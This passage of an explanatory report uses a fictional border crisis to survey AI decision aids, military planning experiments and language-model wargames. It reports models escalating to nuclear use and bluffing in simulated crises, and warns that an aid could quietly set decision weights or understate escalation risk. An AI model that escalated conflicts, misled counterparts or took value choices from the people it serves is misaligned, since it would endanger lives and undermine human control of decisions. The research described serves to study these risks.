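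Even a good model will produce mostly false alarms, because new conflicts are rare. If 20 conflicts begin in 10,000 country-months, a model that predicts 80 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of quiet months will produce 16 correct warnings and 499 false ones. About 3 per cent of its warnings will be right. That may be good enough for deciding where to send an extra analyst, but not a battalion.

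ViEWS would help Marenia very little with the brigade. Most of the violence in its records comes from civil wars, and two deaths are a very small number on its scale. It also counts only deaths, so its forecasts do not cover ultimatums or withdrawals.

### Why a forecast does not show what an action would cause

When the aid puts the chance of a crossing at 5 per cent, that figure already includes a guess about how Marenia will respond. The prime minister needs to know how the chance would change under each response. A conditional forecast comes closer to this, for example by estimating how likely Dostan is to accept a joint inquiry within two weeks if Marenia closes the border crossings. Similarly, a government considering sanctions might ask how likely a withdrawal is if it imposes them.

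Suppose the aid gives a 60 per cent chance that Dostan will accept the inquiry if Marenia closes the crossings, and a 50 per cent chance if they stay open. Marenia closes them, and Dostan refuses. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. The second can't be scored because the crossings did not stay open (a prediction market would refund the bets). Yet Marenia closed the crossings because of the ten-point difference between the two forecasts, which no later event can confirm or refute. Over many decisions, a ministry can directly check its aid's calibration only for the actions leaders choose.

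Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose that Dostan is preparing to attack in 200 of 1,000 crises, and that Marenia's closing the river crossings has no effect on Dostan's plans. Dostan crosses the river in 30 per cent of those 200 crises and in 1 per cent of the others. Marenia has decent intelligence, so it closes the crossings in 80 per cent of the 200 but only 10 per cent of the others.

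| Marenia's action | Crises | Dostani crossings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the crossings | 240 | about 49 | 20% |
| Leaves them open | 760 | about 19 | 2.5% |

A correct conditional forecast would put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent with the crossings closed and 2.5 per cent with them open. A prime minister who read the difference as the effect of closure would think that closing the crossings made an attack eight times as likely, when both the closure and the attack followed from Dostan's preparations. Sanctions records have a related flaw, because governments that are willing to give way may do so when sanctions are threatened, so that sanctions are imposed mostly on governments that are unwilling.

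Alexander reports from conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

He also describes a possible way to turn conditional forecasts into causal ones, which is to make a separate forecast for each combination of the other factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. If a crossing is still more likely with the border closed when all ten factors are the same, closure is more likely to be a cause. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Marenia, however, cannot observe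 the factor that matters most, Dostan's intention. The institute plans to test the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, an option foreign ministries do not have.

### Rare events and opponents who react

Dostan's last five autumn exercises all ended quietly, but five cases are too few to reassure Marenia's staff. Even if each exercise had a 45 per cent chance of turning into an invasion, five in a row would end quietly about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ = 0.05). To distinguish reliably between a true risk of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent, the ministry would need nearly 200 comparable cases. Using the Brier score would not reveal a mistaken forecast of zero risk any sooner. If the true risk is 5 per cent, a forecaster who always says zero scores 0.05 on average, and one who always says 5 per cent scores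 0.0475.

Analysts can widen the sample by including other countries' exercises, but each added case is a little less like the one they are forecasting. Past cases also lose their value when the world changes. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. He lists this among many forecasts about AI that erred in the same direction, which together indicate poor calibration.

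An opponent can also exploit a forecaster's habits. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel under cover of one in October 1973. Metaculus prompts its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is sound advice for most questions. If Dostan knew that Marenia's aid worked this way, it could hold a harmless exercise every autumn so that the aid would predict another one when Dostan was preparing to attack.

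Forecasts can also change the events they describe. If the aid raises its estimate of the risk of a crossing to 40 per cent, Marenia may send a battalion to the ford. Dostan might then abandon a planned attack, making a correct warning look like a false alarm, or mistake the battalion for an invasion force and attack first. To keep the forecasting record accurate, Marenia's analysts can make the question conditional on Marenia's own actions: "Will the brigade cross within seven days if Marenia makes no visible military move?" If the prime minister sends the battalion, they void that forecast and make a new one.

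## Drawing up and comparing options

The next move by Dostan's brigade depends partly on what Marenia does, so the prime minister's staff has to list Marenia's options. For each one, the staff has to state who acts, when, with what, and what follows if the other side refuses. For example, they should write "Close the road crossings at six tomorrow morning and reopen them when Dostan names its members of a joint inquiry" rather than "Put pressure on Dostan."

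### From goals to a list

Staff give the aid a goal, constraints and the available resources. Marenia's goal might be to respond to the two deaths without a war. Its constraints might be that no soldier crosses the border on either map and that the prime minister decides by evening. Its resources include a battalion two hours from the ford, an ambassador in Dostan's capital and the captured sergeant. A language model proposes actions that use these resources, combines them into plans, discards those that break a constraint and writes up the rest.

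Other aids search for options instead of writing them. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program for ground combat that simulates a battle from many starting configurations and keeps looking for better ones. The paper leaves open how best to group the results so that a commander can understand them. Searching works for tank formations because a simulator can score them, but no existing simulator can reliably score diplomatic moves such as an apology.

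The aid can wrongly discard an option without anyone noticing. If it interprets "decide by evening" as "finish by evening", it will drop a three-week survey of the river, even though the prime minister could announce the survey that night. Staff can catch such errors by having the aid list every discarded option with the constraint it supposedly broke.

Generating options adds proposals to the list, while ranking only orders those already on it. Software often mixes the two. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a US Air Force scheme in which one tool ranks the weapons and other means that could produce a desired effect, and another works down the ranking and builds a full plan around each match. Some of the choosing therefore happens before a complete plan exists.

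### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams worked alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the Air Force then compared the teams' tools with people. *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) covers the first sprint. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) gives the results of the first two, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the third.

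| Sprint | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Suggest what actions are possible against a target | Software about seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Software: 10 options in about 8 seconds. People: 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially on a par with people; some options would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build full courses of action | Software: under one minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best system: 97% viable. People: 48% |

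The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools in the DASH-2 experiment each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. DefenseScoop reports that the tools ordered their recommendations by the commander's intent, so in practice the ranking would determine which options a person saw.

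Accounts of how good those options were differ. The department said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the options were not necessarily viable. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. "Hallucination" usually means an invented fact, but this weapon was real and the software's mistake was to ignore the weather. Such an error is harder to spot than an invented fact because only someone who knows the sensor will notice it. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

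The problems in DASH-3 were harder. Six companies and one military software team built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same scenarios. Some tasks were routine, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were unfamiliar, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a Navy vessel drifting without power.

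The headline comparison is between the best of several systems and typical human performance. Henley gives no viability figures for the other systems and does not identify who judged the options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the company behind the 97 per cent figure had standardised the data in the briefing material, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its software. The human teams received the same 20 or so pages, and might also have done better if someone had reorganised them first.

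The organisers deliberately made the task hard for people by giving them one hour, putting them under pressure and setting problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for the figures operators normally use. Real crises are also unfamiliar and rushed, so the handicap is reasonable, but 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how experienced planners do on their usual work.

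Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The result therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the fault Claude described.

Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" essentially meant a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. By that standard, a Marenian plan to shell the Dostani camp would be viable if the guns had the range and enough ammunition. The rating does not cover whether the shelling would be lawful or serve the prime minister's goal, what Dostan would do next, or whether a better option was missing. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13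 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The Air Force combined tools from all three sprints in May 2026. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and completed five or six with the software's help. The full analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop reported on the event. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later sprint, Ohlund says the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. Marenia's problem is of that kind, and the 2025 figures provide little evidence about it.

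### When planners turn to an aid

In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College had access to a language model during four planning exercises. The officers decided when to use it, unlike in DASH, which gave people the tools and measured the output. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), a report by an instructor and a graduate, draws on surveys and the vendor's usage records.

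Students used the model most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and assumptions before proposing anything. They also used it more outside their own specialities. An artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when he had to act as a supply or information planner in an exercise. In the year's largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often learned nothing new from it. Many asked one another instead. The few who kept using it in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because they were the most persistent users. There were few students and nobody scored their plans, so these observations of their habits don't show that the model improved planning.

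Both habits lead people to use the aid when they are least able to notice its mistakes. Early in planning there is no finished product to check an answer against, and any omission carries into every later step. An artillery officer who reads a supply plan may not know that its fuel figure is wrong. Chapa and Cantu point out that models handle general knowledge better than specialist knowledge, so a beginner's question may get a sound answer more often than an expert's. But fewer errors can still do more harm if a smaller share of them is caught. For example, if a model is wrong on 5 per cent of basic points and a beginner catches one error in ten, errors survive on 4.5 per cent of points. If it is wrong on 15 per cent of advanced points and an expert catches eight errors in ten, errors survive on 3 per cent.

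Models leave a lot out of mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for what the models' briefs should contain or avoid, and the best model met 62 per cent of them. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements.

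A reader who checks each sentence of such a brief will therefore find little wrong with it. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". A planner who needs to telephone those governments would notice the omission, but someone new to the region might not. Another language model graded the briefs and agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78 per cent of the items the planners could settle. No officers wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether they would omit just as much.

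### What negotiators want from an aid

Diplomats have less use for hundreds of options in a minute, because an option in a negotiation depends on what the other side will accept. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) examines humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and governments for access to people in need. The researchers interviewed 14 negotiators, then watched 18 others prepare real cases with the names removed. Each of the 18 spent about 20 minutes on one case with ChatGPT, then 20 minutes on another with a tool the researchers had built on GPT-4o.

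The researchers' tool helps a negotiator understand the case before considering any compromise. It sorts the facts and principles in the file into those the two sides agree on and those they dispute, and describes each side's position, reasoning and underlying motives. For each issue, it then lays out possible outcomes between two kinds of limit. A bottom line is the point at which a party would rather walk away, and a red line marks an outcome that breaks a core principle or carries an unacceptable risk. The tool does not recommend an outcome. The negotiator picks one and receives a table of its short-term and long-term risks, for example to field staff and local people.

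In the border incident, both governments agree that two guards died and that a flood moved the river. They dispute who crossed first. Dostan wants the sergeant back, and its motive may be to show its own army that it does not abandon soldiers. Marenia's red line might be any text that accepts Dostan's map. This breakdown suggests an exchange over the sergeant that does not address the map.

Negotiators generally preferred this to ChatGPT's advice on what to prioritise and avoid. One said of that choice, "that's up to me to decide", because he might accept more risk when more lives were at stake. They had reason to be wary of the advice, since in a hostage case ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers. They tolerated occasional factual errors, which they expected to catch by asking colleagues and local contacts, but worried that beginners would miss them.

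They also complained that ChatGPT answered confidently from an incomplete file without asking for what was missing. Newer models still have trouble recognising such gaps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored models on twelve parts of mission analysis, and the models did worst on listing what the commander still needs to know, with a pass rate of 31 per cent.

Ma and colleagues recorded what negotiators liked but did not measure whether they negotiated better. All the participants used ChatGPT first, so practice may have made the second tool seem better than it was. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) also reports that negotiators want help with context, but it quotes some of the same interviews, so it is not independent support.

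### Weighing four options

In the table below, Marenia's staff has scored each option on its list for cost, reversibility and escalation risk. Scores run from 0 to 10, where 10 means cheap, easy to undo or unlikely to escalate. The last two columns combine the scores, and both give cost 20 per cent of the weight. "Calm first" gives 60 per cent to escalation risk and 20 per cent to reversibility, and "flexibility first" swaps those two weights.

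| Option | Legality | Cost | Reversibility | Escalation risk | Calm first | Flexibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the sergeant in exchange for a joint inquiry | Lawful | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Ask a neutral country to survey the river; hold the sergeant until it reports | Lawful if Dostan's consul can visit him | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Close the crossings | Depends on an emergency clause in the trade treaty | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
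| Send the battalion to the ford | Lawful on Marenian soil, but the maps disagree about where that ends | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Returning the sergeant, for example, scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.2 when calm comes first. Swapping the two weights reverses the ranking, although no fact about Dostan has changed. Legality is a requirement rather than part of the sum, since otherwise an unlawful option could outscore a lawful one.

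The result is also fragile between the two extremes. With the weight on cost fixed at 20 per cent, the battalion comes first when escalation risk is weighted below 38 per cent, returning the sergeant comes first above 40, and the survey comes first only between the two. No analyst could show that 40 per cent is right and 38 wrong, because the weight expresses how much danger of war Marenia should accept to keep its freedom to change course. The prime minister answers to voters for that choice. If an aid sets the weights itself, it makes the choice for her, and she could not tell that from a single ranked list.

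The decision-maker should set the weight of each criterion before she sees the scores, so that she can't adjust the weights to favour an option she already likes. But people often discover what they care about only when they look at real options, so she can reasonably change a weight later if the staff records the change and her reason. The staff should also show her which range of weights puts each option first.

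The scores need as much scrutiny as the weights. The battalion scores 9 for reversibility because it can withdraw, but withdrawing would not undo a firefight it had provoked. If the staff accounts for that danger by lowering the score to 3, the battalion falls from first to last, even when flexibility has the highest weight. An AI aid biased towards force could distort the ranking in the same way by understating escalation risk.

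Numbers also draw attention to whatever is easy to count. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) warns of this when discussing COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action. It cites the same precedent as Renic, the American count of enemy dead in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, the total could not measure the Viet Cong's determination, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. Marenia can estimate lost customs revenue to the nearest thousand, but its table of options will omit the anger of stranded Dostani workers unless someone adds it.

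### Long lists with little choice

An AI aid can offer ten options that rely on only two approaches. For example, it might propose sending the battalion to the ford, to the nearest village, by night, with drones, or alongside a warning, but all five depend on frightening Dostan. To see how much choice they have, staff can group the options by how each is supposed to work: frightening Dostan, paying it, reassuring it, bringing in a third party, or waiting.

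Evidence that models produce such lists comes mainly from product design. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Shoppers expressed more interest, on average, in buying the AI ideas, which were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by that measure but were also more alike. Starting new sessions does not fully solve this, since *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do.

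Terwiesch and colleagues made AI-generated ideas almost as diverse as people's by pooling ideas from several companies' models, assigning the model different personas or design constraints, and having people identify unmet needs for the AI to solve. Pooling has limits, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers converge on similar ideas, many of them digital. Marenia's officers could adapt the last method by listing what each group needs, such as an explanation for the guards' families or a way for Dostan's cabinet to back down without humiliation, and asking for options that meet each need. None of these studies tested this method on diplomacy. A company can also discard bad product ideas with little harm, whereas a cabinet may adopt a bad option that reaches it in a paper.

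### Options and goals that drop out of sight

A varied list can still lack the best option. To estimate how many options are missing, the staff can write its own list before reading the aid's. Suppose the staff finds 8 options, the aid finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The aid has found half of the staff's options. If it has also found half of all the options worth considering, there are about 20 in total (8 × 10 ÷ 4). The two lists together contain 14, so about six are missing. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but both probably omit the same awkward options, such as an apology, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

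A well-written plan can also hide the fact that nobody has chosen between conflicting goals. In one MA-Bench crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while it prepares, but does not yet carry out, plans for regime change. The commander needs to know that these goals conflict, because any sign of preparations for regime change would support the charge that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. The graders fail a brief that ignores this conflict or makes regime change part of the protective operation.

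Marenia's aid might write: "Deploy the battalion to deter further incursions while inviting Dostan to a joint inquiry that rebuilds trust." Each half is sensible, but the battalion may frighten Dostan away from the inquiry. The interior minister can read the sentence as a promise of firmness and the trade minister as a promise of talks, so both approve it without settling their disagreement. Staff can expose the conflict by asking which half Marenia would keep if it had to choose. They can also have the aid write separate options, one putting deterrence first and the other the inquiry, and make the prime minister choose between them.

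## Rehearsing options in simulated crises

The staff's table of four options leaves out Dostan's reply to each. The staff could explore those replies before the evening's decision with a wargame, a simulated crisis in which players decide for the parties and an umpire rules on what each decision achieves. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, two opposing teams usually plan and write orders, then a panel, often of subject experts, debates each clash and settles it using the best available data, professional judgement and sometimes dice. In a game about the ford, Marenia's team might close the crossings, Dostan's team might close its own side in reply, and the umpire would rule on how soon Marenia's factories ran short of parts before both teams moved again.

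### The roles a model can play

| Role | In the ford game | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Plays Dostan's cabinet | What Dostan wants, fears and can do, including moves Marenia does not expect |
| Ally | Plays a neighbour that has promised to help Marenia | The neighbour's own interests, and when it would refuse |
| Adviser | Plays a minister, or suggests Marenia's next move | The disagreements real ministers would have, and the facts of the game so far |
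| Umpire | Rules on whether a night patrol reaches the ford unseen | Consistent rulings, each with a reason the players can dispute |
| Note-taker | Records who decided what, when and why | Completeness, including objections that nobody took up |

The note-taker role carries the least risk because players can check the minutes against their own memory. The opponent is the hardest role to check, because nobody in Marenia knows how Dostan's cabinet would respond. If a model plays Dostan too timidly, every option looks safe. In *Playing the Adversary*, a report on an AI opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, Wolfe (2026) notes that most interest in AI for crisis management has gone to tools that assist decisions, and far less to whether AI can act as a realistic adversary.

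The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the umpire the dominant player, because whoever rules on the moves controls the world that everyone else sees. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much an AI model's rulings vary, using 378 player actions from nine games. Each player stated the odds of success, the umpire turned them into a target number, and the roll of a twenty-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and varied only how the umpire set the target. When a model could adjust a number from the rulebook, having it rule again on the same actions changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When it set the number itself, ruling again changed 14 to 16 per cent. Swapping Claude Opus 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

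Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four model umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successes changed by only 8. One of the exercise organisers' published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and every repeat changed how often it appeared. Epstein tested stability rather than accuracy, and the players followed a script, so the experiment does not show which rulings were right.

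The main appeal of using a language model as an umpire is speed. According to War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, rulings in the college's rule-bound games were laborious and the results were mixed, so a few seminars tried simpler exercises in which language models sped up the rulings. Marenia's staff could keep most of that speed by giving the model a rulebook figure for each kind of move, letting it adjust the figure for a stated reason, and having the note-taker log the figure and the reason.

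### Two early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model play all eight invented nations in each game, which lasted fourteen simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some nations had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it. The team tested five models and ran ten games with each model from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and no incident.

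The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for leaving things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. In the neutral games, the average score for nations played by GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some games with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps. All the models built up their armed forces.

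In the neutral games, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game, or 0.2 per cent of the nearly 600 actions in each. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm took about 20 per game, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues present their work as an illustrative proof of concept. Even the "neutral" opening gave nations conflicting goals, and no humans played the same game for comparison. The researchers suspect that the models picked up a bias from scholarship that focuses more on how states escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) later adapted their code to study the legality of targeting.

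*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human teams with teams simulated by three GPT models in the same crisis game. The human players were 214 national-security experts, divided into 48 teams, who advised a US president during an invented crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, teams set the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia.

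GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count treats all actions as equally important, and the models were not consistently more aggressive or more cautious than the experts. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon do the targeting more often. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last.

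The simulated discussions were poor, with team members making short statements and rarely disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's actions, so a staff would probably have wasted its time writing careful profiles of Dostan's ministers for these models.

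### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike.

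On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models received descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Software compared the two sides' choices and gave territory to the side that had escalated further. A side won the game by taking a five-point lead.

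In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of games, and at least one threatened strategic strikes, which target cities and the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent.

| Share of each model's games that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
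|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, all by accident |

These figures look startling beside the nuclear benchmark, in which GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use. Part of the gap arises because a model in a game has a new chance to escalate on every turn. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent per turn and the turns were independent, 18 per cent of twenty-turn games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18).

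Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved the use of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but their most accommodating action was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

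The game's rules may explain much of this behavior. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could benefit both. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, the leader would lose allies by backing down, and the first-strike briefing stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that never conceded may simply have been playing the game well. People might have played it in much the same way, but Payne had no human players.

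GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175, the level of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between threatening major cities and issuing a final warning. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on a turn when Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other details. Marenia's staff could separate them by playing the same crisis with and without a deadline for Dostan to act.

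An accident rule also affected the results. Once a model reached the nuclear levels, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing its action with one that was one to three steps higher. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened this way. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's graphs mix these accidents with the models' own choices. Payne separates them in his text, but a reader who saw only the 14 per cent in the table would wrongly attribute the accidents to the model's choices.

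The models' ability to bluff may be the most useful result for rehearsal, because an opponent that always did what it announced would be poor practice for a negotiator. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels its actions exceeded its signals 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Another article in War on the Rocks praises Payne's design but describes treating the games as proof that AI will necessarily make crises more dangerous as a sweeping interpretation.

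### Instructions that reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) changed a few words in Rivera and colleagues' game to see whether this would reduce escalation. They used the neutral opening and one small model, Mistral-7B, which had relatively little safety training, and ran ten games with each version.

| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
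|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting worked far better than giving it a summary of the research. The de-escalation instruction eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per game, and lowered the final day's score from 11.1 to 6.5. Scores still rose over the fourteen days in every version.

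Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can easily change a model's level of aggression. That is also a reason for caution, because a careless or hawkish user could presumably raise it just as easily. The study did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave everything away would have scored very well. The effect may also differ between models, given how GPT-3.5 reacted to a briefing that mentioned avoiding escalation.

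Such an instruction is reasonable for a model that advises Marenia, if the prime minister wants restrained options and knows about the instruction. It would be a mistake for a model that plays Dostan, because Marenia would be rehearsing against an opponent it had instructed to be gentle.

### Whether simulated advisers behave like real groups

Marenia's staff might also want to simulate their own cabinet to see how ministers would react to a proposal before presenting it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of simulation against foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. In those experiments, people decided alone, in one of 406 groups of equals, or in one of 365 groups where a leader decided after hearing advisers.

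The experiments examined three biases: taking more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, seeing hostile intent behind an incident because people died in it, and discounting a proposal because an adversary made it. Zhu and colleagues recreated the groups, replacing each participant with a GPT-4o agent whose profile was drawn from the original survey. The agents read a shared chat, spoke or passed in each round, and each gave a private decision at the end.

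In five of the six comparisons, changing the wording or facts shifted the human and simulated groups in the same direction. In four of the six, the human and simulated results matched on whether the effect was statistically significant. The directions differed for an adversary's proposal in groups with a leader, where the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero but the simulated one was clear. A simulation could therefore help the staff guess that ministers will take more risks if a paper dwells on what Marenia stands to lose.

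Simulation would be much less useful for predicting who will object. In two of the three experiments, members of simulated groups with a leader gave more similar answers than real members did. In the third, which involved a choice about risk, their answers differed slightly more. Zhu and colleagues also looked for personal traits that made someone's decisions more or less sensitive to the change. They found six in the human data and eleven in the simulated data, with none in common. That fits the earlier failure to distinguish pacifists from sociopaths, though both results come from models that are now old.

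Simulated people were also a poor supplement to a small human sample. Zhu and colleagues drew 120,000 unrepresentative samples of the human participants and used simulated answers to correct them. The correction reduced the error in 41 per cent of the samples, and on average the human answers alone were more accurate. They recommend using simulation to choose which experiments to run with people. If Marenia can bring together five retired diplomats for two hours, their reactions are better evidence than a simulated cabinet's.

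### Eighteen games out of twenty

Suppose Marenia's staff runs 20 simulated games to test the option of closing the crossings. One model plays both Marenia's ministers and Dostan's cabinet, and also acts as umpire. In 18 of the games, Dostan agrees to a joint inquiry within two weeks, and someone writes "90 per cent chance of success" in the prime minister's brief.

If the games were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for 18 successes out of 20 would run from about 70 to 97 per cent. The interval estimates how often the model would end the game that way under the same instructions, so playing 2,000 games would narrow it without adding any information about Dostan.

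The log shows that in all 18 games, the model playing Dostan concludes that lost trade would hurt more than an inquiry. The same model predicts that conclusion when playing Marenia and rules that the trade losses are severe when acting as umpire. All three roles share one assumption, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single player's opinion. In the other two games, Dostan's cabinet refuses because the closure has stranded its seasonal workers.

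Let *p* be the probability that Dostan's real cabinet cares mainly about trade. Suppose it would accept the inquiry 90 per cent of the time in that case, but only 10 per cent of the time if it cares mainly about the workers. The chance of acceptance is then

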